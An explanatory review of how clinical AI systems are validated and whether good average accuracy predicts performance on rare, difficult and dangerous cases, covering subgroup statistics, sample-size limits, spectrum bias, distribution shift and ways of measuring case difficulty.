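# Does clinical AI that does well on common cases do well on rare and difficult ones?

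## Common, difficult and dangerous cases in clinical validation

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses patterns learned from data to diagnose, triage or treat patients. Some systems do one narrow job, such as marking a suspected tumour on a scan. Others are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions from doctors or patients about almost any complaint. Before a system is used, its developers normally test it on cases whose correct answers they know and report its average performance. Common conditions make up most of a test that resembles everyday practice, and many of them are easy to recognise, so the average mostly reflects how the system does on them. The errors that hurt patients most may occur in other cases, such as an unusual disease or an emergency that looks like a minor complaint. Researchers, developers and regulators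 disagree about how well a good average predicts performance on those cases.

### Validation and its measures

Here, "validation" means gathering objective evidence that a finished device consistently does what its intended use requires. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses the word this way. AI developers often use it for a stage of tuning a model while they build it, but the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 asks companies to avoid that usage in their applications.

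Clinical validation starts from the system's intended use, meaning the patients, setting and decision it is for. Testers then assemble a validation set of cases with known correct answers. They can include every patient seen at a clinic over some months, which keeps the mix realistic, or add extra patients with the disease so that there are enough of them to analyze. This choice affects the result because measured accuracy varies with the mix of mild, severe and atypical cases, which statisticians call the spectrum effect.

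Each case also needs a correct answer, and the method that determines it is called the reference standard. For a suspected tumour, it may be laboratory examination of surgically removed tissue. For a condition that becomes clear over time, it may be follow-up. Where neither is possible, a panel of experts votes. Mistakes in the reference answers affect every result calculated from them. If the panel overlooks a subtle fracture, a system that finds it is counted as raising a false alarm.

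Many narrow systems give each case a score, and someone has to choose the operating point, the score above which the system reports a finding. Suppose that a system has examined 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease (the numbers are invented):

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the patient | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| System clears the patient | 10 | 810 | 820 |
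| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients a system flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 90 of them, but it also flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Only half of the 180 flagged patients are ill, and that proportion depends heavily on how common the disease is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 9 correct flags and 99 false ones.

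A lower threshold might let the system catch 97 of the 100 diseased patients while clearing only 700 of the 900 healthy ones. To compare systems without picking a threshold, testers report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the system scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. The table's patients make 90,000 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.95 would mean that the diseased patient had the higher score in 85,500 of them. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. A hospital can't work out from a high AUC how many patients the system will miss at the threshold the hospital uses. Language models that reply in prose often produce no score, so testers count correct answers instead.

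Readers can judge such figures only if they know how the testers made these choices. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu et al., 2025) provides a checklist for reporting them, based on consultation with more than 240 people. The checklist covers the datasets, how the testers evaluated the AI, and possible bias.

In the United States, the FDA decides whether a company may market a system, based on reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness or substantial equivalence to a device already on the market. In any country, whoever signs off on a system's safety accepts the risk that remains in its intended use. But sensitivity counts the ten missed patients in the table equally. It would be 90% whether they all had slow-growing tumours or all had aggressive ones.

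### How common, how difficult, how harmful

A case's rarity, difficulty and clinical risk are easily confused. A case is rare if the disease, or the way it presents, accounts for a small share of the patients the system will be used on. A case is difficult if a specified group of people or models often gets it wrong. Clinical risk is the probability that an error harms the patient, combined with the severity of that harm.

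Figures for human doctors show how far the three can separate. Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, took the yearly number of new cases of 15 dangerous diseases and multiplied it by the share that doctors miss or diagnose late, and by the share of patients who die or become permanently disabled as a result. Three of the diseases look like this:

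| Disease | New US cases a year | Missed or late | Patients seriously harmed | Number harmed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1,242,000 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 10,000 |
| Stroke | 952,000 | 17.5% | 9.8% | 94,000 |
| Spinal abscess | 14,000 | 62.1% | 36.7% | 5,000 |

Heart attack is common and deadly, but easy for doctors to diagnose. Stroke is nearly as common, yet doctors miss more than ten times as large a share of cases. Spinal abscess, a pocket of infection in the spine, is rare, difficult to diagnose and dangerous, which is the combination people tend to have in mind when they worry about rare cases. A patient with an abscess is almost four times as likely as a stroke patient to suffer serious harm from a misdiagnosis, but missed strokes harm nearly nineteen times as many people. Stroke, sepsis, pneumonia, blood clots in the veins and lung cancer together account for 38.7% of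 the estimated 795,000 serious harms from misdiagnosis each year, so a safety test covering only rare diseases would miss much of the harm.

These estimates are rough, with a plausible range for stroke of 51,000 to 148,000 people harmed. Newman-Toker and colleagues had no separate measurement of how often each missed disease leads to harm. They adjusted a general rate of harm per error using severity weights from malpractice claims, so the table is better evidence of how often doctors miss a disease than of the harm that results.

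A different way of counting gives much lower rates. Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, studied 302,837 emergency admissions of older Americans and looked for patients whom an emergency department had sent home in the preceding nine days. After they subtracted the rate of unrelated visits, 3.2% of admissions appeared to follow a missed diagnosis. Spinal abscess again had the highest rate, at 15.6%, though it made up only 0.1% of admissions. But not every rare condition was missed often. Aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, made up 0.6% of admissions and had a rate of no more than 5%. Newman-Toker and colleagues put the share missed at 35.6% for dissection and aneurysm together. Part of the gap is probably because Lin, Burke and colleagues did not count a diagnosis that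 came late within a single hospital visit as a miss.

Lin and colleagues also found that, among patients with bleeding in the brain, those with an apparent missed diagnosis were less likely to die within 30 days than the others (31.5% against 37.5%). A likely reason is that doctors send home the patients with the mildest symptoms, so the missed cases were difficult partly because they were less severe.

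Some cases are rare and difficult but harmless. Osteopoikilosis is a benign inherited condition that leaves small dense spots in the bones and affects about one person in 50,000. Doctors mostly find it by chance on an X-ray taken for another reason, according to the case report *Incidental Diagnosis of Osteopoikilosis Using Plain Radiography*. An AI system that ignored the spots would usually do the patient no harm. A system that mistook them for cancer spread to the bone could do considerable harm, because that mistake leads to unnecessary and costly investigations, as *Traumatic Fracture in a Patient with Osteopoikilosis* warns. *Macro-aspartate Aminotransferase* describes a similar problem in blood tests, a rare and benign cause of a raised liver enzyme that doctors sometimes investigate as far as a liver biopsy. Clinical risk therefore depends on the particular error and the particular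 case, not on the disease alone.

Which cases are difficult also depends on who is assessing them. *RareLens* (2026) reports a trial of a language-model system for rare diseases on 371 rare cases and 916 others. At the initial step, deciding whether to raise an alert for a rare disease, physicians alone caught 36.9% of the rare cases and the system caught 78.4%. Overall accuracy barely reflected this difference. It was between 76.4% and 82.9% for the system alone, for physicians alone and for physicians using the system. These figures imply that physicians alone correctly raised no alert for at least 92% of the other cases, and the system for at most 85%, which kept the averages close.

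### Three questions and the main positions

The evidence on clinical AI bears on three questions, and a system could do well on one and badly on another:

1. Does accuracy carry over from easy cases to difficult ones?
2. Does it carry over from common cases to rare ones?
3. Do the cases that testers judge difficult coincide with those where an error carries high clinical risk?

Some people expect a model that has learned most of medicine to remain competent on cases nobody tested, which would make its average accuracy informative about those cases. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, write for Microsoft that AI can "blend both breadth and depth of expertise" in a way no single physician can. Their system, running on OpenAI's o3 model, solved 85.5% of 304 demanding cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The 21 physicians they tested, who had no access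 to colleagues or textbooks, averaged 20%. This is evidence that cases difficult for doctors need not be difficult for AI. It is weaker evidence that competence carries over from common cases to difficult ones, because the test included only hard cases, and King and Nori say that performance on common, everyday presentations needs further testing.

The closest thing to an official version of this view is a discussion paper that the FDA issued in August 2026 on devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The agency is considering a "competency assessment" modelled loosely on how physicians are trained and evaluated. The reason, quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), is that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for testing on a representative sample to be practical. Medical examiners cannot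 test everything either, so they ask a candidate about some diseases and infer competence on the rest. Whether that inference is as safe for software is an open question, and the FDA has not committed itself to it. The proposal adds clinical confirmation to the benchmark tests and discusses monitoring after sale. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the paper is a set of 26 questions, not draft or final guidance.

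Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, writing about image-reading systems around 2019, argue in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification* that clinical safety "isn't about average performance", because averages conceal the errors that matter. They imagine an AI system and a group of doctors who each detect 95% of cancers, where 5% of the cancers belong to an aggressive subtype that kills quickly if treatment is late. The doctors watch for that subtype, but the AI system learned only the label "cancer" and may miss most of it. The system could miss all 50 aggressive cancers in 1,000 cancers, find the other 950 and still score 95%. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon use the term "hidden stratification" for poor performance on a subgroup that the labels do not distinguish.

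They propose labeling such subgroups and reporting results for each. Nobody can do that for every subgroup, since one skin-disease dataset alone had more than 2,000 diagnostic categories, so they would test only "subsets of concern", where the system is likely to do badly and an error would be dangerous. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance also recommends evaluating performance across subgroups, but its examples are differences of age, sex, healthcare setting and equipment, not subtypes of a disease.

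Azhir, Murphy and Estiri (2025), in *The Average Patient Fallacy*, trace poor performance on rare cases to how models are trained. A model learns by reducing its average error, and a pattern that appears in one case in a thousand contributes very little to that average. They propose reporting a "rare case performance gap", accuracy on common cases minus accuracy on rare ones. CLAI's *The Average Patient Fallacy* (2025), a plain-language essay from the same group, gives an example of 95% accuracy on common cases and 60% on rare ones, a gap of 35 points. If the rare cases were 1% of the total, overall accuracy would still be 94.65%. Training on average error can produce such a gap, but it may not always do so, since what a model learns from common cases may also help it with rare ones.

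Azhir and colleagues use both rarity and clinical importance to decide which cases get attention. They multiply the inverse of a condition's prevalence by a score for its clinical importance, and suggest explicit monitoring above a threshold such as 100. But a very rare condition can pass that threshold even if it does little harm. Osteopoikilosis, which affects one in 50,000 people, would pass with any importance score above 0.002. Azhir and colleagues also warn of a "reverse" fallacy, in which developers improve performance on rare cases at the expense of common ones, and they propose keeping performance on common cases above a fixed baseline.

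A third group holds that testers have to measure harm directly because neither averages nor subgroup results are enough. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, say it remains unclear whether gains in medical knowledge indicate that a system manages patients safely. They took 100 real cases in which generalist doctors asked specialists for advice, and had experts rate the possible actions in each for benefit and harm. The AI advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a test the patient needed. Counting correct diagnoses would not detect these omissions, even with the cases sorted into subgroups.

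*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) goes further and calls benchmark accuracy "a poor proxy for clinical safety", citing the 24.6% among its evidence. That figure comes from the worst system in the range, and it supports only the narrower claim that high scores on knowledge tests do not guarantee safe advice. Accuracy could still be a useful proxy for safety. To find out, testers would have to score many systems on both accuracy and harm and see whether the more accurate systems are also safer.

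## What statistics allows one to infer about rare cases

A system's overall accuracy is an average of its accuracy on each subgroup, weighted by the subgroup's share of the patients. Error rates average in the same way. If a subgroup makes up a share *w* of the patients, the overall error rate *e* is

*e* = *w* × (error rate in the subgroup) + (1 − *w*) × (error rate in everyone else)

The last term can't fall below zero, so the first term can't exceed *e*. Dividing by *w* gives an upper bound:

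error rate in the subgroup ≤ min(1, *e*/*w*)

Suppose a system is right about 98% of 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have a rare disease. All 100 could be among its 200 errors, and it would still be about 99% accurate on the other 9,900. An overall accuracy of 98% rules out total failure only on subgroups larger than 2% of the patients. For a subgroup of 10%, the error rate could be as high as 20%. These are worst cases, and the system could also have made no errors on the rare disease.

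Overall sensitivity is also an average across groups, weighted by each group's share of the diseased patients. AUC is not, because it compares pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, who may come from different groups. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) splits the overall AUC into pairs within each group and pairs across groups. If a group supplies 1% of the diseased patients and 1% of the healthy ones, only one pair in 10,000 has both patients from that group. A system could rank all of those pairs incorrectly and lose only 0.0001 of its overall AUC.

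### How many rare cases a test needs

Testers can avoid the bound by testing the subgroup directly. If a system has no misses in *n* independent cases, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It follows from the fact that a system with a true miss rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of no misses in *n* cases. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, and testers treat higher miss rates as ruled out. Because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln((1 − *p*)ⁿ) is about −*np*, that value is about 3/*n*.

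Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 cases without a miss. If the disease affects one patient in 10,000, testers who include everyone who comes in need about 3 million patients. A hospital that sees 50,000 patients a year would take 60 years to supply them. A single miss raises the requirement to about 474 cases, or 4.7 million patients. Even a system with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would fail the 300-case test 78% of the time by missing at least one case.

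A perfect score on a few cases means little, because a system that gets ten out of ten right could still have a miss rate of 26%. According to *KAISEN* (2026), a study of audits of clinical risk models, a clean result looks the same in the printed output whether there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the subgroup was too small.

### Enriched test sets

Most testers can't test on 3 million consecutive patients, so they usually enrich the test set. They collect confirmed cases from registries and hospital records and add a sample of other patients. They then estimate sensitivity from the confirmed cases and specificity from the other patients. In an abstract for the 2016 conference *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues report that very low prevalence forced them to sample this way when they compared two methods of screening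 children's hearing at school entry.

The plain average over an enriched set has no clinical meaning, because the testers chose the mix of cases. They can correct it by multiplying each group's error rate by that group's share of real patients and adding the results, which is called reweighting. Suppose a system gets 30 of 300 rare cases wrong and 14 of 700 common ones. Its raw error rate is 4.4%. If the rare disease affects one real patient in 10,000, the reweighted rate is 0.0001 × 10% + 0.9999 × 2%, or 2.0%. That is the right figure for the average patient, but the 10% error rate on rare cases barely affects it, so testers have to report that rate separately.

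Reweighting also requires knowing what share of each group was sampled. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* explains that researchers who collect patients and controls separately, from a population of unknown size, can't calculate how likely a flagged patient is to be ill. A nested design solves this by starting with a defined group of patients suspected of having the disease. Researchers take all the confirmed cases and a known fraction of the other patients, then scale that fraction up to represent everyone without the disease in the original group.

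Weighting cannot make up for patients who never entered the records. Doctors order confirmatory tests selectively, so a collection of confirmed spinal abscesses contains the ones that somebody suspected. Patients whose abscesses were mistaken for ordinary back pain may be missing, and a second opinion from software would matter most for them.

Testers who are short of rare cases may also test several versions of one patient's case, changing the age or the wording. Ten versions of 30 cases give 300 answers but not 300 independent cases, because a system that has learned wrong information about the disease is likely to fail on all ten versions. The usual correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions per case and *ρ* is the correlation between results on versions of the same case. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 answers are equivalent to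 about 55 independent cases, and a perfect score puts the upper bound on the miss rate at 5.5% instead of 1%. With a correlation of 1, they are equivalent to 30 cases, and the bound is about 10%. Versions are still useful for testing whether irrelevant details change the advice.

### The spectrum effect

A large test set can mislead too if its patients are unusually easy to classify. In *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) warned that a test may look more accurate than it is unless the study includes a broad range of both diseased and healthy patients. Their examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen blood test for cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection. Early optimism about both tests gave way to disillusionment, which they thought better study designs might have prevented.

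Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain the mechanism in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Many diseases lie on a continuum, and doctors diagnose them when some quantity, such as blood sugar, passes a threshold. Every measurement has some error, which mostly changes the results of patients close to the threshold. A study that compares severely ill patients with clearly healthy people therefore leaves out most of the people whom the test would get wrong. For instance, a pregnancy test would look more accurate at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are in the first weeks of pregnancy.

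In a hypothetical example, a family doctor reads two reports on the same test for bacterial infection. The first compared infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with orthopaedic patients, and found 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The second tested the general population and found 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. If 100 of the doctor's next 1,000 patients have a bacterial infection, the test would miss 3 of them based on the first report's figures and 28 based on the second's. The probability that a patient with a positive result is infected would be 78% based on the first report and 50% based on the second.

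*Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) analyzed 184 studies to see how much study design affects results. It used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in a diseased patient divided by the odds in a healthy one. According to the review *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, studies that recruited patients and controls separately overestimated this ratio about threefold compared with studies that recruited them together. Tripling the ratio raises sensitivity and specificity by much less than threefold. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a ratio of 16, and tripling it to 48 corresponds to about 87% for both. That increase still cuts the apparent number of missed patients by more than a third.

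Rutjes and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, repeated the analysis on 487 studies and found that those that did not enrol patients consecutively had odds ratios about 1.5 times as high as those that did. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, by contrast, excluding the studies that had recruited separate controls barely changed the pooled accuracy. But only five studies remained, and the interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect.

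*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* applies the same criticism to AI. Validating an algorithm on clearly diseased and clearly healthy patients leaves out the other illnesses and look-alike conditions it will encounter in a hospital. The effect also appears outside medicine. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) found that unfamiliar image collections contained more of the kinds of images that confuse models, and identified this shift as a major source of lost accuracy.

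### Does accuracy carry over?

So far, the statistics show only that a system could get near-perfect results on common diseases and still fail completely on a rare one. A defender of average accuracy can reply that real models seldom behave like that.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) provide the best evidence for this reply in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images, and tested them on data like the training data and then on data that differed in some way, such as wildlife photographs from new camera locations. Models that did better on the familiar data almost always did better on the unfamiliar data. When the researchers plotted one accuracy against the other, on a scale that stretches out the values near 0% and 100%, the models fell close to a straight line, which in most comparisons accounted for more than 90% of the variation between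 models. The pattern also held in a comparison on satellite images that scored each model on the region of the world where it did worst.

The line is mainly useful for ranking models. Models are usually less accurate on the new data than on the original data, and nobody knows how much less until someone has tested several models on the new data. A hospital with one system, and no results for any system on spinal abscess, can't use the line to estimate how accurate its system is on that condition.

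Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, including a clinical one in models that look for breast cancer in images of tissue. Among models that were about 95% accurate on images from the hospitals that supplied their training data, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Miller and colleagues suggest that part of this spread may arise because images from the same slide or hospital resemble one another.

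D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, offer an explanation for such scatter. Many different models can fit the same training data equally well and score about the same on an ordinary test. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when this happens. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, identical except for the random numbers that set some of their starting values. On pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data, the models' AUCs varied more than on the standard test. There were only 287 of these pictures, but sampling noise was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). A similar experiment on skin conditions gave weaker results. The ten models varied more on some skin types than overall, but the extra variation looked like more than noise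 for only one skin type. In both experiments, average performance would have given the developer no reason to prefer one of the ten models.

The clues a model relies on seem to matter more than rarity alone. Developers worry especially about spurious correlations, clues that accompany the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that relied heavily on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they already suspected. Such a clue raises average accuracy but fails on any cancer that nobody has marked.

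Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, compared the two problems by training 500 models on each of several image datasets, using a mixture of 90% majority and 10% minority cases. When the minority was merely rare, accuracy on the two groups rose together along a slightly curved line. When the training data also contained a spurious correlation (cats mostly indoors, dogs mostly outdoors), the line curved much more, and over part of it models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority. Overall accuracy could still rise, because the majority counted for 90% of it.

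This complicates the argument of Azhir and colleagues that training on average error must neglect rare cases. They reason that if rare cases make up 1% of the data, their influence on training is at most about one ninety-ninth that of common cases. That holds if an average rare case has no more influence than an average common one. But once a model has learned the common cases, its errors on them are small, and each case it still gets wrong has more influence.

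Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality and tested them on 71,433 images from a hospital system absent from the training data. Across the models, accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on new ones had a correlation of 0.86, much as Miller and colleagues would expect. They then searched for images on which the pattern reversed and found a subset of 55,000, more than three-quarters of the new images, on which models with better accuracy on familiar images tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.60). Patients with disease of the lining of the lungs were somewhat overrepresented in this subset.

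Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using one group of models and confirmed the reversal on others, including models with different architectures. This makes it less likely that they found odd subsets by luck after searching through many images. In the published version, they conclude that pooling different kinds of case can create the positive correlation.

However, ordinary accuracy had a near-zero correlation with accuracy on the images that models most often got wrong, so it barely helped predict which model would do better on them. This may be partly because an image can't separate good models from bad ones if nearly every model fails on it or its label is wrong.

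The reversal also disappeared when Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together and had no special training for the task. On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.94. The researchers caution against interpreting this as robustness, because the models may have been trained on the public datasets, or the "familiar" images may be as unfamiliar to them as the others. Still, the result is a reason not to apply findings from narrow image classifiers directly to the large general models now in use.

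Later work suggests that developers can sometimes predict or reduce a model's poor accuracy on subgroups. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods that estimate a model's accuracy on new data without knowing the right answers. The methods failed on subgroups created by strong spurious correlations but worked reasonably well on subgroups without them. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, used a standard set of bird photographs in which the background is a misleading clue. Giving more weight to the training images whose classification flipped most easily under a small disturbance raised accuracy on the worst subgroup from 57.3% to 80.8%. In intensive care data, *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) added patients from other sources to the training set and found no considerable trade-off between overall and subgroup performance.

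### Forecasting failures that have not yet occurred

The rule of three doesn't account for how close a system came to failing on the cases it passed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to use that information. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so each question has its own probability of producing a bad answer. Testers can estimate this probability by asking the question many times, or sometimes from the probabilities the model assigns to words. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, to estimate the highest probability of a bad answer in a much larger set of questions.

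Jones and colleagues convert each question's failure probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. At high scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score should fall in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI fails 0.1% of the time on the riskiest question in 100 and 1% of the time on the riskiest in 1,000. The negative natural logarithm of the failure probability then falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in questions, the AI will fail about 4.6% of the time on the riskiest question in 10,000 and about 13% of the time on the riskiest in 100,000.

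Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the worst case among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is good for such a long extrapolation, but a factor of ten is the difference between a 1% failure rate and a 10% one. Across a wider set of misuse forecasts, their method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

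The forecasts rest on assumptions that are hard to guarantee in a clinic. The test questions must come from the same mix as the later ones, and there must be enough of them to reach the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. Asking one question 1,000 times gives a more precise estimate of how the system does on that question, but finding one it handles worse requires new questions. If a disease affects one patient in 10,000, a test of 1,000 ordinary patients will probably include nobody who has it. If the system fails on that disease for a reason unrelated to its other errors, the ten highest scores will contain no sign of the problem. The method also predicts how bad the worst case will be but cannot identify which patient it will be.

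### Measuring the rare case performance gap

Azhir and colleagues' proposed "rare case performance gap" measures the problem directly, as the difference between common and rare cases in accuracy, sensitivity or AUC. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the rare side, because common cases are plentiful. If a system is 60% accurate on rare cases, as in their example, ordinary sampling error gives these margins:

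| Rare cases tested | 95% margin of error on the gap | Consecutive patients needed if 1% are rare cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±21 points | 2,000 |
| 100 | ±10 points | 10,000 |
| 369 | ±5 points | 36,900 |

If the measured gap is 35 points on 20 rare cases, the true gap could be anywhere from about 14 to 56 points. That is enough to show that something is wrong, but a true gap of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. Enrichment reduces the number of patients needed but introduces the selection problems described above.

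Azhir and colleagues also propose a calibration measure, which checks whether a system is right 90% of the time on rare cases where it reports 90% confidence. This measure needs more data because testers have to group the cases by confidence. If they split 300 rare cases evenly among ten confidence levels, each level has 30 cases and a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points.

A pooled gap is also an average, so the subgroup bound applies to it too. A system with 95% accuracy on rare cases could get every case of one disease wrong if that disease makes up 5% of them.

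Suppose testers avoid this by finding ten cases of each of 30 rare diseases, and the system misses none of the 300. Its average miss rate across the 30 diseases is then probably below 1%. For any single disease, though, ten cases without a miss are still compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%. The result applies to a thirty-first disease only if the 30 resemble it. If the 30 were a random sample of all rare diseases, the rule of three, applied to diseases instead of patients, would allow serious failure on up to one in ten of the others. But testers pick diseases for which they can find cases, so the 30 are not a random sample. Whether a model that recognises those 30 also recognises a spinal abscess depends on which signs of illness it has learned to use, and testers can find out only by trying it on patients with spinal abscesses.

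## How case difficulty is measured and whether the measures agree

To test whether clinical AI is as accurate on difficult cases as on easy ones, testers first have to sort the cases by difficulty. They can record who gets each case wrong, or estimate difficulty from something easier to collect, such as an expert's opinion or the length of the case description. These methods often rank the same cases differently, and a case that is difficult for doctors may be easy for a language model.

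### Ratings, time, text and confidence

The simplest method is to ask experts to rate each case. An expert can spot what makes a case deceptive, such as an early symptom that points to the wrong organ. But raters often know the diagnosis, so it looks more obvious to them than it would to a doctor meeting the patient. Their ratings also describe how hard a case is for doctors, which may be a poor guide to how hard it is for software.

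Language models can also rate difficulty. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models to sort reading and writing questions from a college admissions test into easy, medium and hard. All the models struggled to identify the questions that students found hard. GPT-5.4, the newest model, tended to rate questions as easier than they were, perhaps because most were easy for it.

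Another measure of difficulty is the time spent on a case. A radiologist who spends ten minutes on a scan has probably found something puzzling in it. For a language model, testers can count the words of reasoning it produces before it answers. But time measures effort, and some of the worst errors are made with little effort, since a doctor can mistake a spinal abscess for ordinary back pain in a minute.

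Testers can also estimate difficulty by counting the words or reasoning steps in a question, but this works badly for medical exams. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) describes earlier work on 12,038 questions from the US medical licensing exam. No single feature of the text had a correlation above about 0.11 with difficulty for examinees, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Exam writers follow guidelines that tell them to leave out padding, misleading details and accidental clues, which removes much of the variation that might have indicated difficulty.

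In a companion paper, *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026), the same researchers gave Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, several hundred exam questions, along with how difficult each was for examinees, and asked it to find patterns. It rejected question length and the number of answer options as explanations. Questions tended to be easy when every clue pointed to one typical answer, as in a question about a sleepy man who snores loudly, where obesity is the finding that best supports sleep apnoea. In the exam for physician assistants, difficult questions often required a fact that examinees could not work out from the question. These patterns are best treated as hypotheses, because describing them to other models did not consistently improve those models' difficulty ratings.

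A model's confidence in its answers is easy to collect. In *Comparison of GPT-4o With Human Performance*, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 120 questions from a Polish vascular surgery exam and rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. It got 73% right, but its confidence did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. It got four of the first 13 questions wrong and gave all four answers the top rating. Testers can instead use the probability that a model assigns to each answer option, which carries more information than whether the answer was right or wrong.

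### Disagreement between readers

In medical imaging, testers often treat a case as difficult if two doctors disagree about it. Sung, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application*, tested software that looks for broken neck bones on CT scans. Two radiologists read all 328 scans and disagreed on 25. Subtracting those from the totals gives the software's results on the others:

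| | Radiologists disagreed | Radiologists agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Software correct | 15 of 25 (60%) | 284 of 303 (94%) |
| Fractures found | 7 of 14 (50%) | 133 of 141 (94%) |

Disagreement between radiologists was therefore a good warning that the software might fail. But 19 of its 29 errors were on scans where the radiologists agreed, because there were twelve times as many of these scans, and a test restricted to disputed scans would have missed those errors.

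The most difficult scans may not have been in the test. Sung and colleagues excluded eight scans, five because three radiologists could not agree on an answer and three because the diagnosis remained indeterminate. This was reasonable, since nobody can score an answer without a reference standard, but such exclusions make a test set easier than clinical practice. Agreement between radiologists can also mislead about difficulty, because a scan looks easy if both miss the same fracture.

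Difficulty measured this way also depends on who the readers are. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a study of X-rays of cats and dogs, used disagreement among its readers, including the AI system under test, to decide which findings were ambiguous. A published commentary objects that this can confuse the difficulty of a case with the performance of the readers. One careless reader can make an easy X-ray look ambiguous. The study also took the majority view of the same readers as the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them shared would count as correct.

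### Pass rates and item response theory

Exam boards can measure difficulty more directly, by counting how many examinees get a question right. AI testers can do the same with a large group of models. But a raw pass rate depends on who took the test. If 60% of first-year students answer one question correctly and 60% of specialists answer another, the second question is harder.

Item response theory corrects for this by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

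P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

In the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. A test-taker with an ability of 1 has a 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%, chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 1/(1 + exp(2)), or 12%, chance on a question of difficulty 3. Testers use software to find the abilities and difficulties that best fit a table of right and wrong answers. If every test-taker answers every question, the model ranks the questions in the same order as their pass rates do. Its main advantages are that it puts questions and test-takers on one scale and allows comparisons between people who took different tests.

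This scale appears to let a safety tester predict accuracy on difficult cases from accuracy on easy ones. If a system gets 98% of common cases right, and those cases have difficulty 0, its ability is about 3.9. The Rasch model then predicts 71% accuracy on cases of difficulty 3.

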